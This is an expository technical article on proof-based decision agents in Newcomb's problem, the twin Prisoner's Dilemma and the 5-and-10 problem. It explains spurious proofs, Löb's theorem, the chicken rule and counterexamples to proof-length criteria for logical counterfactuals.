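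Benson-Tilsen accepts that this gives correct evaluations in worlds where the payoff depends only on the output. He keeps the statements about A anyway, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by deduction. Someone must mark the places where X goes before the general version can be stated, just as in the cruder method of replacing each call with a constant.

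A program need not mark which part of it is the agent. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that a programmer could replace each call to the agent with the agent's full code, leaving one long program with no inputs and nothing labelled as the agent's choice. This also limits a proposal from the discussion of the halting-oracle post. A reader there suggested that a conditional statement might count as serious if it has a proof that ignores the code of A. The two statements for Newcomb's problem meet that standard, but the reader already doubted that every serious statement would. The standard also assumes that one can tell A's code from the rest of U.

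### Why the unequal outcomes drop out

The derivations reach only two of the four entries in each payoff table, because supposing a value for A() puts the same output at both call sites. The other entries, 1,001,000 and 0 in Newcomb's problem and 3 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, require different outputs at the two sites.

If we suppose both A()=1 and A()=2, S can derive U()=1,001,000, but it can also derive 1 = 2 and then any number for U().

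The dominance argument runs into the same difficulty when carried out in S. It supposes that the million is in the box and that the agent takes both. But S can prove from the text of U that if `box2` is 1,000,000, then A()=1. Adding "A()=2" gives a contradiction, so S can prove "if the million is there and A()=2, then U()=1,001,000", but this is worthless because S can also prove the same statement with 5 in place of 1,001,000. A two-boxer can correctly answer that this only shows how closely Slepnev's program ties the contents of the box to the choice, since the program has no way to describe a full box in front of an agent that takes both.

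The text of U excludes these outcomes, and a different text can allow them. If the other player always makes the opposite move, the last line becomes `return payoff[(A(), opposite(A()))]`, where `opposite` swaps C and D. Assuming A()=C now leads to the pair (C, D) and a payoff of 0, while assuming A()=D leads to (D, C) and a payoff of 3, so the agent correctly defects.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the agent for which the missing 3 matters from the first step. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks for each action whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome, and returns the first action for which it does. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma it starts with 3. If S has no proof that either C or D leads to 3, the agent moves on to 2, finds the proof for C and cooperates. Unlike Slepnev's agent, it never reaches the statement about D.

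The derivations don't by themselves rule out proofs that assign a different utility to the same action. S might indirectly prove "A()=2 implies U()=1,001,000". From this and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000", S could derive "A()=2 implies 1,000 = 1,001,000", and hence that A does not return 2. So S can prove a second utility for an action only if it can also prove that A does not return that action.

### Using a statement whose if-clause is false

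Slepnev's agent returns one action, so at least one of its two statements has a false if-clause. If it takes one box, "A()=2" is false, and so is "U()=1,000", since U returns 1,000,000. The agent still used "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" to reject action 2.

The agent asserts only the implication, which is true, and never the if-clause, so it is not reasoning from a falsehood. By choosing an action, the agent also makes the if-clause of the statement about that action true. When it returns 1, "A()=1" is true, and U()=1,000,000 follows. Nesov describes this as deciding the output of the environment by deciding the action. If S is sound, the agent therefore always gets the utility it expects from its chosen action.

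The rejected action has no such guarantee. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* observed that the agent's success doesn't show what would have happened if it had returned the other action. He thought the phrase “what would have happened” had no clear meaning beyond the fact that the agent had found a certain theorem. In Newcomb's problem, the figure of 1,000 still deserves some trust because its proof applies equally to agents that take both boxes.

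The arrangement is harmless if S cannot prove which if-clause is false. If S could prove that A does not return 2, it could also prove "A()=2 implies U()=u" for every number u, and the agent might find one of those proofs before the useful one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that settles for 5 instead of 10 because of such a proof. As long as S can't refute either if-clause, each action has only one provable utility, and the two if-clauses seem to describe two possible worlds. Nesov says that consequences *appear* consistent, although one of the two worlds is impossible.

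S may well be able to prove that A returns either 1 or 2, but it must not prove which. *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) draws the same distinction. The agent's action provably equals one of the available constants, but the agent can't prove which one.

S can't take the last step and prove that A()=1, even though it has both statements and the code of A, which picks the action with the higher utility. S would first have to rule out that A also finds a proof of "A()=2 implies U()=2,000,000". Such a proof would exist if S were inconsistent, so S can rule it out only by proving its own consistency, which a consistent S that includes PA can't do. Participants in the 2010 discussion gave this as the reason an agent has such difficulty predicting its own choice.

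This blocks the most obvious route to a proof of A()=1, but there may be others. The two derivations did not use the code of A, but the agent's search covers every proof in S, including ones that do.

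## How a valid proof can lead the agent to the worse action

The agent that Slepnev described in 2010 lists every conditional utility statement it can prove within its length limit, then returns the action with the highest utility on the list. If it proves two different utilities for one action, it keeps both on the list. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but a small change to how it keeps its list makes it take both boxes, even though S still proves nothing false.

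### Why the 2010 agent takes one box

Suppose S is sound, the agent considers only actions 1 and 2, and the limit is high enough to allow the natural proofs, which trace how U uses the agent's output.

1. The agent finds "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000", so the highest utility on its list, u, is at least 1,000,000.
2. Let a be the action listed with u. The agent returns a, so A()=a.
3. S proves "A()=a implies U()=u", and S is sound, so the statement is true. Its if-clause is true as well, so U()=u.
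4. U therefore returns at least 1,000,000. An agent that takes both boxes gets only 1,000, so a must be 1.

The same steps work for the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 in place of 1,000,000, since U returns only 1 when the agent defects.

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev called the reason "very weird" and advised readers to read it more than once. The argument uses only the first statement in the list.

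The list may still contain the results of *spurious proofs*. A spurious proof validly proves a conditional utility statement, but only by refuting its if-clause. For example, if S proves that A does not return 2, it also proves "A()=2 implies U()=0", and the same statement with any other number in place of 0. The four steps show that no spurious result can be at the top of the list, but not that the agent finds no spurious proofs. If "A()=2 implies U()=2,000,000" were at the top, the agent would take both boxes and U would return 1,000, so S would have proved a falsehood.

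S therefore has no proof of "A()≠2" that is more than a few lines shorter than the limit, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof of that statement about 2,000,000. S does have a longer proof. The agent is an ordinary program that always stops, so S can trace its whole run and show that it returns 1. This trace includes the agent's check of every proof up to the limit, so it is much longer than any of those proofs. The agent is safe because it stops searching before it reaches a proof that long. For such a program, S only needs to be consistent. S can prove what A and U return by tracing them, so a false statement at the top of the list would lead to a contradiction within S.

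Telling the agent outright that it maximises utility can lead to a contradiction. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed this axiom: if "A()=a implies U()=u" and "A()=b implies U()=v" both hold, and u is greater than v, then A does not return b. In Newcomb's problem, the axiom and the two natural statements give A()≠2, and hence A()=1. But since A()≠2, the statement "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000" also holds. Because that is more than the million for one box, the axiom also gives A()≠1, which is a contradiction. The agent's own reasoning stays consistent because its code considers only the conditionals it *finds a proof of*, whereas the axiom applies to every conditional that *holds*.

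### A limit that the problem does not supply

In Newcomb's problem, any limit above the length of the natural proofs works, and raising it further does no harm. But a limit that is high enough for one world may be too low for another. Suppose U reaches 1,000,000 by a very long calculation, so that only the natural proof about two boxes fits under the limit. The agent then has only one utility on its list, 1,000, and takes both boxes. Slepnev suggested that if the agent finds no proofs at all, it could return a random action or zero.

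A high limit also requires a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than 10^130 strings of 100 symbols, and a search through all possible proofs has to check most of them. When a reader remarked that the method was too slow even for the Newcomb program, Slepnev agreed that it was "completely impractical". He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider alternatives.

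The limit came up again in the discussion of *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* ("cousin_it" is Slepnev's name on LessWrong, and UDT is updateless decision theory). The post deals with utilities that are arbitrary real numbers, which a program can't always compare. Its agent spends a fixed time searching for proofs that an action's utility is *at least* some rational number, then takes the action with the highest bound it has proved. The four-step argument works for this agent too.

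A reader proposed a different way to end the search, in which the agent would narrow the range of possible utilities for each action and act once the ranges no longer overlapped. The post's author had tried this and knew how it could fail. If S quickly proves "A()≠1", meaning that the agent won't take one box, it then also proves that one box yields exactly 0. The agent compares this with the correct figure of 1,000 for both boxes, sees no overlap and takes both. This can happen even if S is sound. The reader answered that the chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action that S proves it won't take, would prevent this failure.

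### Keeping the first utility instead of the highest

That exchange left open whether S would ever prove "A()≠1" for such an agent. An agent from Benson-Tilsen shows that it can. The agent uses a provability oracle, so it needs no length limit, and it keeps only one utility for each action:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        for each utility u, in the order listed for a:
            if S proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
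                keep u for a and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest kept utility
```

In Newcomb's problem, if the list for one box starts with 0 and the list for two boxes starts with 1,000, the agent takes both boxes. The reasoning, carried out inside S, is as follows.

1. Suppose that S proves "A()≠1".
2. Then S also proves "A()=1 implies U()=0", because the if-clause is refuted.
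3. The agent tests this statement first for action 1, so it keeps 0.
4. S proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" from the text of U. The agent tests this statement first for action 2, so it keeps 1,000.
5. Since 1,000 is more than 0, the agent returns 2. Therefore A()≠1.

S can carry out this argument because "the oracle answers yes" means that a proof exists, which S can express in arithmetic. So S proves "if 'A()≠1' is provable, then A()≠1". By Löb's theorem, S then proves "A()≠1" without assuming that it is provable. Steps 2 to 5 therefore describe what the agent actually does. It keeps 0 and 1,000, takes both boxes and receives 1,000.

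The natural proof of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" still exists, and the oracle would confirm it, but the agent never asks because it has already kept a utility for action 1. Everything the agent relied on is true. It receives the 1,000 it expected, and "A()=1 implies U()=0" is true because the agent does not return 1.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma goes the same way if the agent tests 0 first for cooperation and 1 first for defection.

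| Action | Utility tested first | Utility from the natural proof | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If S proves that the agent does not cooperate, the agent keeps 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, so it defects. By Löb's theorem, S does prove that the agent does not cooperate, so both copies defect and each gets 1 instead of 2.

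The agent's choice depends on the order of the lists. If the list for one box starts with 1,000,000, the natural proof ensures that the agent keeps that figure, and it takes one box. In the derivation, S has to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on that proof", which it can do only if it can prove the order in which the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen traces the failure to this kind of self-knowledge.

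This failure can also occur when the programmer chooses an ordinary search order. Suppose both lists run upwards from 0, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the higher-numbered action, as Benson-Tilsen's does. If S proves "A()≠1", the agent keeps 0 for one box and at least 0 for two boxes, so it returns 2 even if there is a tie. Löb's theorem applies as before, and the agent takes both boxes. If ties go to action 1 instead, the same argument with the actions swapped shows that S proves "A()≠2", and the agent takes one box. It passes the test, but only after keeping 0 for two boxes, where the natural proof gives 1,000. Whether the agent gets a million or a thousand depends here on a tie-breaking rule unrelated to the problem.

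### The 5-and-10 problem

Decision theorists usually discuss this failure in a simpler world, where the agent can take 5 or 10 dollars and U returns the amount taken. The *5-and-10 problem* is to design an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world and still reliably takes the 10. This world has no predictor and no copy of the agent, so the difficulty can't come from the features that divide one-boxers from two-boxers.

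*Embedded Agency* describes an agent for this world that takes the 10 by default. It takes the 5 only if it finds a proof that taking the 5 yields some utility x, that taking the 10 yields some utility y, and that x is greater than y. One would expect it never to find such a proof. But consider this statement, P:

"A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0."

If the agent can find a proof of P, it will take the 5, and U will return 5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10. So if P is provable, P is true, and S can prove this implication from the two programs. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the 5. *Embedded Agency* adds that the mistake is stable, since more thinking only confirms it.

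In Newcomb's problem, an agent with this design does well only if its default is the worse action. If it takes one box by default and switches only if it proves that taking both is better, a spurious proof makes it take both. If it instead takes both boxes by default and switches only if it proves that taking one is better, the natural proofs establish that one box is better, so it switches and gets the million.

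In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein calls agents with a built-in fallback "meliorizers". Fallenstein attributes the problem to comparing actions, which requires a statement about an action that the agent won't take. That statement can be true simply because the agent won't take the action. A "satisficer" avoids this by looking only for a proof that some action achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. If S is sound and the agent acts on such a proof, it achieves the goal. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one, but this doesn't make them safe, because a meliorizer fails without trying to prove that.

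A satisficer needs a suitable goal, though. In Newcomb's problem, the goal "at least 1,000,000" leads it to take one box, "at least 1,000" permits either choice, and no action achieves "at least 1,001,000". The 2010 agent in effect sets its own goal, the highest utility it can prove, so the argument for its success needs only the statement about the action it takes. Fallenstein counts Slepnev's system among the vulnerable ones, but describes it as having a single provable number for each action, which fits the version that keeps the first utility it finds. For taking the 10, the 2010 agent would keep both a spurious utility of 1 and the natural utility of 10, and would act on the higher one, provided the limit admits the natural proof.

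*Embedded Agency* argues that uncertainty does not reliably prevent the usual mistake, although people often suggest that real agents would avoid it because they can never be certain of their own behaviour. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the mistake in the case it considers 95 percent likely. Uncertainty can also lead an agent to attach the wrong consequences to an action. If an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it may expect a right turn to go badly because it imagines itself damaged.

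### A supplier of misleading proofs

The agents considered so far look for their own proofs. Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this family, and two readers asked for a precise example. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), supplied one in which the agent receives its proof from another program and checks it before acting. With the worse action labelled 5 instead of his 1, the programs are:

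```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 5 else 10

def A(P):
    if P correctly proves, for some action a and utility u,
            "A(Q())=a implies U()=u" and also "U()≤u if A(Q())≠a":
        return a
    otherwise, choose an action by some other method
```

The program Q supplies proofs to A. Slepnev first tried to give A a finished proof P about A(P), but a proof can't be long enough to contain itself. Q avoids this problem because a short program can generate a long proof. A accepts a proof only if it shows that action a yields u and that any other action yields at most u. This looks like a sensible safeguard, because a natural proof of that kind would show that a is the best action.

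Let X be the statement "A(Q())=5 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠5 implies U()≤5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. X and Q refer to each other, which programmers can arrange by *quining*, a technique that lets a program refer to its own text.

As before, if X has a proof, then Q finds it, A checks it and returns 5, and U returns 5, so both halves of X are true. S can prove this implication from the text of the programs, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent therefore takes 5 when it could have had 10, even though the proof it acts on is valid.

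The same supplier can make the agent fail both standard tests. In Newcomb's problem, Q would look for a proof of "A(Q())=2 implies U()=1,000, and A(Q())≠2 implies U()≤1,000". If such a proof exists, A takes both boxes and gets 1,000, which makes the statement true. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the statement would be that defecting yields 1 and not defecting yields at most 1.

In the comments, Nesov pointed out that Q, unlike an ordinary search, would reject a natural proof that 10 is better and keep looking for one that favours 5. Such a proof is guaranteed to exist because the agent will act on the search's result. The agent in *Embedded Agency* has the same bias built in, since it responds only to proofs in favour of the 5.

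A programmer can also create a badly behaved supplier by accident. Slepnev imagined adding a long, complicated computation to U just before it returns 10. The natural proof that taking the 10 is better must follow this computation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof can ignore that branch and stay about the same length. If a programmer, for innocent reasons, made the search start with actions likely to have short proofs, the agent might take the 5. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead to the right action, and nobody could tell from the result that anything was wrong.

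A reader asked whether a world could be written to fool an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length, and Slepnev didn't know. Another reader posted several attempts, and Slepnev questioned steps in the proofs. In one of the last attempts, the misleading statement was provable, but U would then return 5 for the supposedly worse action and 0 for every other action. The agent was therefore right to choose it, and the reader withdrew the example.

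### Does the shorter proof show the real consequence?

In the original 5-and-10 world, an agent that searches the shortest proofs first takes the 10, because the natural proofs are very short. This suggests a general test for telling real consequences from spurious ones. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not Y", then Y really is what would happen if X were true. He did not formally define "much shorter" or "really", and his colleagues called the idea the "trolljecture".

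Slepnev's long branch already gave a reason for doubt. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point: if one rewrites the world so that it behaves identically but is harder to predict, the shortest proof may bypass the complicated part and be spurious. Sam Eisenstat then gave a counterexample that needs no padding, which he set out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

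```
def U():
    if A() != 1: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10" else 2
```

Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent, and practically everyone who uses PA believes it is, so action 1 should actually yield 10. Yet PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0", as follows.

1. Add to PA the axiom "A()=1 and U() is not 0", and call the result T.
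2. In T, PA must be consistent, since U would otherwise return 0 after action 1.
3. In T, the agent's search must have succeeded, since it returns 1 only in that case. So PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10".
4. If PA proves this, it can also prove that the search succeeds, and hence that A()=1. It therefore proves U()=10 as well.
5. So PA proves the very axiom that T adds to it. Adding something PA already proves can't make a consistent PA inconsistent, so T is consistent.
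6. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes the added axiom. PA therefore proves "A()=1 implies U()=0".

PA has no proof of the opposite statement, "A()=1 implies U() is not 0", because PA can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially, the agent would take action 1, and U would return 0. Since only "A()=1 implies U()=0" has a proof, the criterion picks 0 as the real consequence of action 1. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

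One could reply that we shouldn't trust intuition in such a strange world. Eisenstat answers by pointing to step 3, where the proof goes from the action back to the search that caused it. This inference is valid, but people don't reason this way when they ask what an action would lead to. In a causal diagram, one cuts the links between the action and its causes before looking at its effects, and nobody had an equivalent of that cut for proofs.

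In the example above, one of the two proofs doesn't exist. To test whether the trick depends on this, Eisenstat gave the agent's search a length limit, n. The length of the proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0" then grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Any proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10" must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. The second statement can still be proved in PA by tracing the agent's computation and showing that it doesn't return 1. But that proof is also spurious, because it works by refuting the if-clause. Comparing lengths in this world therefore means comparing two proofs, neither of which is based on what action 1 would do.

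The counterexample does not show that the criterion fails for Newcomb's problem as Slepnev wrote it. There, the text of U determines the utility of each action, and the natural proofs are short. In Eisenstat's world, utility depends on the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. Still, an agent that must handle unfamiliar worlds can't rely on a test that works only when the natural proof is easy.

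*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding the facts one cares about to the premises. With "PA is consistent" and "A()=1" as premises, one can prove U()=10 from the text of U in a few lines, while a proof of U()=0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. Both results are provable because the premises contradict each other, but the shorter proof now gives the right one. This version failed too, as noted later at the top of the post.

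Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a stronger version, which adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes the counterexample. An action pays 10 if a certain statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the statement has neither a short proof nor a short disproof. By assuming that the agent takes the action, one can again reason backwards to the truth of the statement, and so to a payoff of 10. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless later based a theory of impossible worlds on proof length, but had to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation.

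## The rule that blocks misleading proofs, and the full proof of success

A spurious proof works by refuting an if-clause, so it needs S to prove "A()≠a" for some action a. Nobody had found a reliable way to tell spurious proofs from natural ones, so the agent that Slepnev and Nesov described in 2011 prevents the refutation instead. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action at once.

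This instruction is called the *chicken rule*, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov dates his first explicit version, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", to about April 2011. When Slepnev later proposed a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much neater result there.

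### The three steps of the 2011 agent

```
def A():
    # Step 1: the chicken rule
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A()≠a": return a
    # Step 2: one utility for each action
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is none: break down
    # Step 3: choose
    return the action with the highest utility found
```

Step 2 has no length limit and keeps only one utility for each action. Without step 1, the agent could take both boxes because it happened to test a utility of 0 first for taking one box.

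A reader suggested counting an action as worth 0 if S proves no utility for it, so that the agent wouldn't break down. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he didn't want to call the agent's choice optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility.

Another reader doubted that an oracle could answer any questions about A, since A calls the oracle. A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but it can't answer every question about programs that use it. Slepnev replied that A uses the oracle only for questions about searches through the proofs of S, and those searches are ordinary programs, whatever the proofs are about.

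### The proof for Newcomb's problem

Assume that S is sound. The two natural statements, "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000", follow from the text of U. Slepnev calls this Lemma 1. His Lemma 2 is that S proves no other utility for either action.

1. Suppose that S also proves "A()=1 implies U()=42".
2. With the natural statement, this gives "A()=1 implies 42 = 1,000,000". S therefore proves "A()≠1".
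3. Step 1 of the agent now finds at least one action that S has refuted, and returns the first one it finds. This is action 1, unless S has also refuted action 2 and the agent checks action 2 first.
4. In either case, A returns an action that S has proved it does not return. S has proved a falsehood, which contradicts the assumption that S is sound.

The same argument works for any other wrong utility and for action 2, which establishes Lemma 2. The rest is short.

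5. By the reasoning in lines 3 and 4, S proves neither "A()≠1" nor "A()≠2", so the agent gets past step 1.
6. In step 2 it can find only 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both.
7. In step 3 it returns 1. Both calls in U return 1, and U returns 1,000,000.

The order in which step 2 tests the utilities no longer matters, because each action has only one provable utility.

If S is sound, the chicken rule never triggers, but including it in the code changes what S can prove. Without the rule, S could prove "A()≠1" by Löb's theorem, because such a proof would lead the agent to take both boxes. With the rule, a proof of "A()≠1" leads the agent to take one box if it checks that action first, so the Löb argument fails.

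Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the rule to the halting problem argument. No universal predictor can correctly predict whether every program halts, because someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A sound S exists, so here the same argument shows only that S can't predict the agent's action.

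### The same proof for the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural statements are "A()=C implies U()=2" and "A()=D implies U()=1". The most tempting wrong statement would be "A()=D implies U()=3", where 3 is the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates.

1. Suppose that S proves "A()=D implies U()=3".
2. With the natural statement about defection, this gives "A()=D implies 3 = 1", so S proves "A()≠D".
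3. The rule makes the agent return D, or return C if S has also refuted C and the agent checks C first. Either way S has proved something false, so a sound S doesn't prove the statement in line 1.
4. The same holds for every other wrong utility. The agent finds 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and returns C.
5. The other player is the same program and gets the same answers from the oracle, so it also returns C. Each player gets 2.

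Nesov argues that the rule does no harm in this game, even though it makes the agent unpredictable and each player benefits from being able to predict the other. The only predictions S loses are unconditional ones, such as "A()=C". S can still prove that *if* the agent cooperates, so does its copy, and the agent needs only this conditional link.

### Why consistency is not enough

The proof assumes that S is sound. To see what can happen if S is consistent but not sound, let S be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". S contains PA, so S also proves that S is inconsistent. Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2 in Newcomb's problem.

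1. An inconsistent system proves everything, and S proves that S is inconsistent. S therefore proves that there is a proof of "A()≠1" in S.
2. From the code of A, S concludes that the chicken rule makes the agent return 1. So S proves "A()=1", and with it "A()≠2".
3. S does not prove "A()≠1", because that would contradict "A()=1" and S is consistent.
4. The oracle therefore answers no for action 1 and yes for action 2. The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000.

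In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with this S defects if it checks C first, and its copy defects too. If the agent checks its actions in the opposite order, it passes both tests.

The discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows what the agent needs beyond the consistency of S. If S proves that the agent doesn't take the first action checked, S can also prove that the rule then makes the agent take it, so S is inconsistent. A consistent S therefore never refutes the first action.

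Now suppose that S refutes the second action. S can prove that the rule then makes the agent return one of the two actions, so S proves that the agent returns the first. But the rule leads to the first action only if S refutes that action, and we have just shown that S is inconsistent in that case. S can prove both of these facts too, so it proves its own inconsistency.

So with two actions, the agent passes if S is consistent and does not prove its own inconsistency. Each additional action requires a slightly stronger condition, but soundness is enough for any number of actions.

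### A proof that S cannot carry out

S can prove Lemma 1 but not Lemma 2. By Lemma 2, S fails to prove certain statements. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so Lemma 2 implies that S is consistent. If S is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

A sound S also cannot prove "A()=1". If it did, it would also prove "A()≠2", and the rule would make the agent take an action that S had proved it would not take.

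One reader thought this undermined the whole result. He argued that the post proves A()=1, so any system in which someone carries out that proof also proves A()≠2 and must be unsound. The others answered that the chicken rule responds only to proofs in S, the system the agent consults. The people who study the agent work in a different system, where they can prove A()=1 without triggering the rule.

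One participant suggested that if S is PA, the proof should be valid in something like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is sound. PA with the added axiom "PA does not prove its own inconsistency" is much weaker than ZFC but also suffices for two actions. The agent could use ZFC as its S instead, but then anyone proving its success would have to assume that ZFC is sound as well.

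### The rule without an oracle

Nesov also gives a version for an agent that has no oracle and searches proofs in order of length. Let L be the length of the longer of the two natural proofs. Before using utilities to choose an action, the agent checks all proofs up to length M, slightly more than 2L. If one of them proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action.

Suppose the agent had a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0" no longer than L. Combining this with the natural proof about one box would give a proof of "A()≠1" only a few lines longer than 2L. That is within M, so the rule would apply and S would be unsound. The agent therefore finds only correct utilities in proofs up to length L, and it finds one for each action.

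The programmer has to know L in advance. A reader noted that M is part of the agent's code, so raising M might lengthen the proofs about the agent and so raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen in general. In Newcomb's problem the natural proofs don't use the agent's code, so a larger M doesn't make them longer.

The 2023 post *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a similar rule, which was found independently and later turned out to have a name already. For each action, an agent that follows this rule searches ever longer proofs until it finds one showing what utility the action yields. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action.

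Here the consistency of PA is enough. If the search found a proof of "A()≠1", the agent would return 1 after a finite number of ordinary steps, so PA could also prove "A()=1" and would be inconsistent. This argument doesn't work for the oracle agent, because PA can't prove that the oracle's negative answers are correct.

The guarantee is weaker than Nesov's. It rules out any refutation as short as the utility proof that the agent uses, so the agent can't rely on a proof that first refutes the if-clause. But a wrong utility might have a short proof of some other kind, and a refutation would appear only when that proof is combined with the longer natural proof. The post suggests searching for refutations slightly past the utility proof, for example by 100 steps. By Nesov's calculation, the number of extra steps would have to exceed the length of the natural proof.

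### Which action an agent without the rule takes

An oracle can't simply replace the length limit of Slepnev's 2010 agent. With an oracle instead of the limit, the agent would consider every provable utility for every action and take the action with the highest, breaking down if there is no highest. If S proved that this agent breaks down, S would prove that the agent takes neither action, and so would prove every utility for each. There would then be no highest utility, and the agent would break down. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that the agent breaks down, and so the agent does break down.

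Benson-Tilsen proved a theorem that predicts which action his own agent takes. The agent keeps only the first utility it can prove for each action.

The agent keeps an action's true utility unless S refutes the action. If S refutes it, S proves every utility for that action, so the agent keeps the first one it tests.

The theorem compares these numbers. One utility *ranks above* another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action, which is how the agent breaks ties. An action *dominates* another, in a sense peculiar to this paper, if its true utility and its first tested utility both rank above the other action's first tested utility. An action is *safe* if it meets two conditions:

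- It dominates every action whose true utility ranks above its own.
- No action whose true utility ranks below its own dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher true utility, so taking both boxes is safe only if it dominates taking one. Let f₁ be the first utility tested for taking one box and f₂ the first tested for taking both. Since ties go to action 2, the agent takes both boxes exactly when f₁ ≤ 1,000 and f₁ ≤ f₂.

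Suppose first that both inequalities hold. Then the figure the agent keeps for taking both boxes, whether f₂ or 1,000, is at least f₁. The argument from Löb's theorem for the figures 0 and 1,000 therefore works here too, and the agent takes both boxes.

For the other direction, suppose that the agent takes both boxes.

1. S is sound, so it doesn't refute action 2, and the agent keeps the true figure of 1,000 for both boxes.
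2. The figure it keeps for one box is therefore at most 1,000. It can't be the true figure of 1,000,000, so it is f₁, and f₁ ≤ 1,000.
3. Suppose that f₁ were greater than f₂. If S proved "A()≠2", the agent would keep f₂ for both boxes and f₁ for one box, so it would take one box. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove "A()≠2".
4. But the agent takes both boxes, so S would be unsound. Hence f₁ ≤ f₂.

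The following examples show how the choice depends on these two numbers.

| First tested for one box (f₁) | First tested for both boxes (f₂) | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Both boxes |
| 0 | 0 | Both boxes |
| 500 | 0 | One box |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | One box |
| 1,000,000 | Any utility | One box |

If defection is the higher-numbered action in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent defects exactly when the first utility it tests for cooperating is at most 1 and no greater than the first it tests for defecting. If each list can start with 0, 1, 2 or 3, the agent defects for seven of the 16 possible pairs of first utilities.

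### Testing the highest utilities first

In the fourth row of the table, the agent succeeds only because the transparent box holds only 1,000. If that box holds 3,000, then f₁ = 2,000 is below both 3,000 and f₂ = 5,000. The agent then takes both boxes and gets 3,000, although taking one box would still yield a million.

To avoid this in every world, the agent has to start each list with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest. Benson-Tilsen shows as a corollary that no other order guarantees the best action when the programmer knows only the available actions and the possible utilities. If some list starts lower, there is a world in which another action dominates the one on that list, and the agent never takes the dominated action, however much it would yield.

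Suppose both lists for Newcomb's problem start with 1,001,000, the largest amount in the payoff table. If S refuted an action, the agent would keep 1,001,000 as that action's utility and then take an action with that utility. Since S is sound, U would have to return 1,001,000, which it never does when both calls run the same program. So S refutes neither action, and the agent finds the correct utility of each.

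This order of testing has the same effect as the chicken rule, without a separate instruction. Benson-Tilsen therefore describes playing chicken as the only way to win, but his result covers only agents that keep the first provable utility and know their search order. It does not cover the 2010 agent, which avoids the problem by stopping its search early.

### The cost to the agent's self-knowledge

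Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the rule himself, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, where the agent still gets the million, but it hurts the agent when reliable information about its choice is available before it chooses.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes someone in a 5-and-10 problem who pictures the number they will choose just before choosing it and at no other time. Using brain scans, one can show that this person will choose 5. An outside observer can use that information safely, since the rule responds only to proofs in S. But if "A()=5" became an axiom of S, then S would prove "A()≠10", the rule would make the agent take the 10, and the axiom would be false. So an agent with this rule can't have a true axiom that states its own choice.

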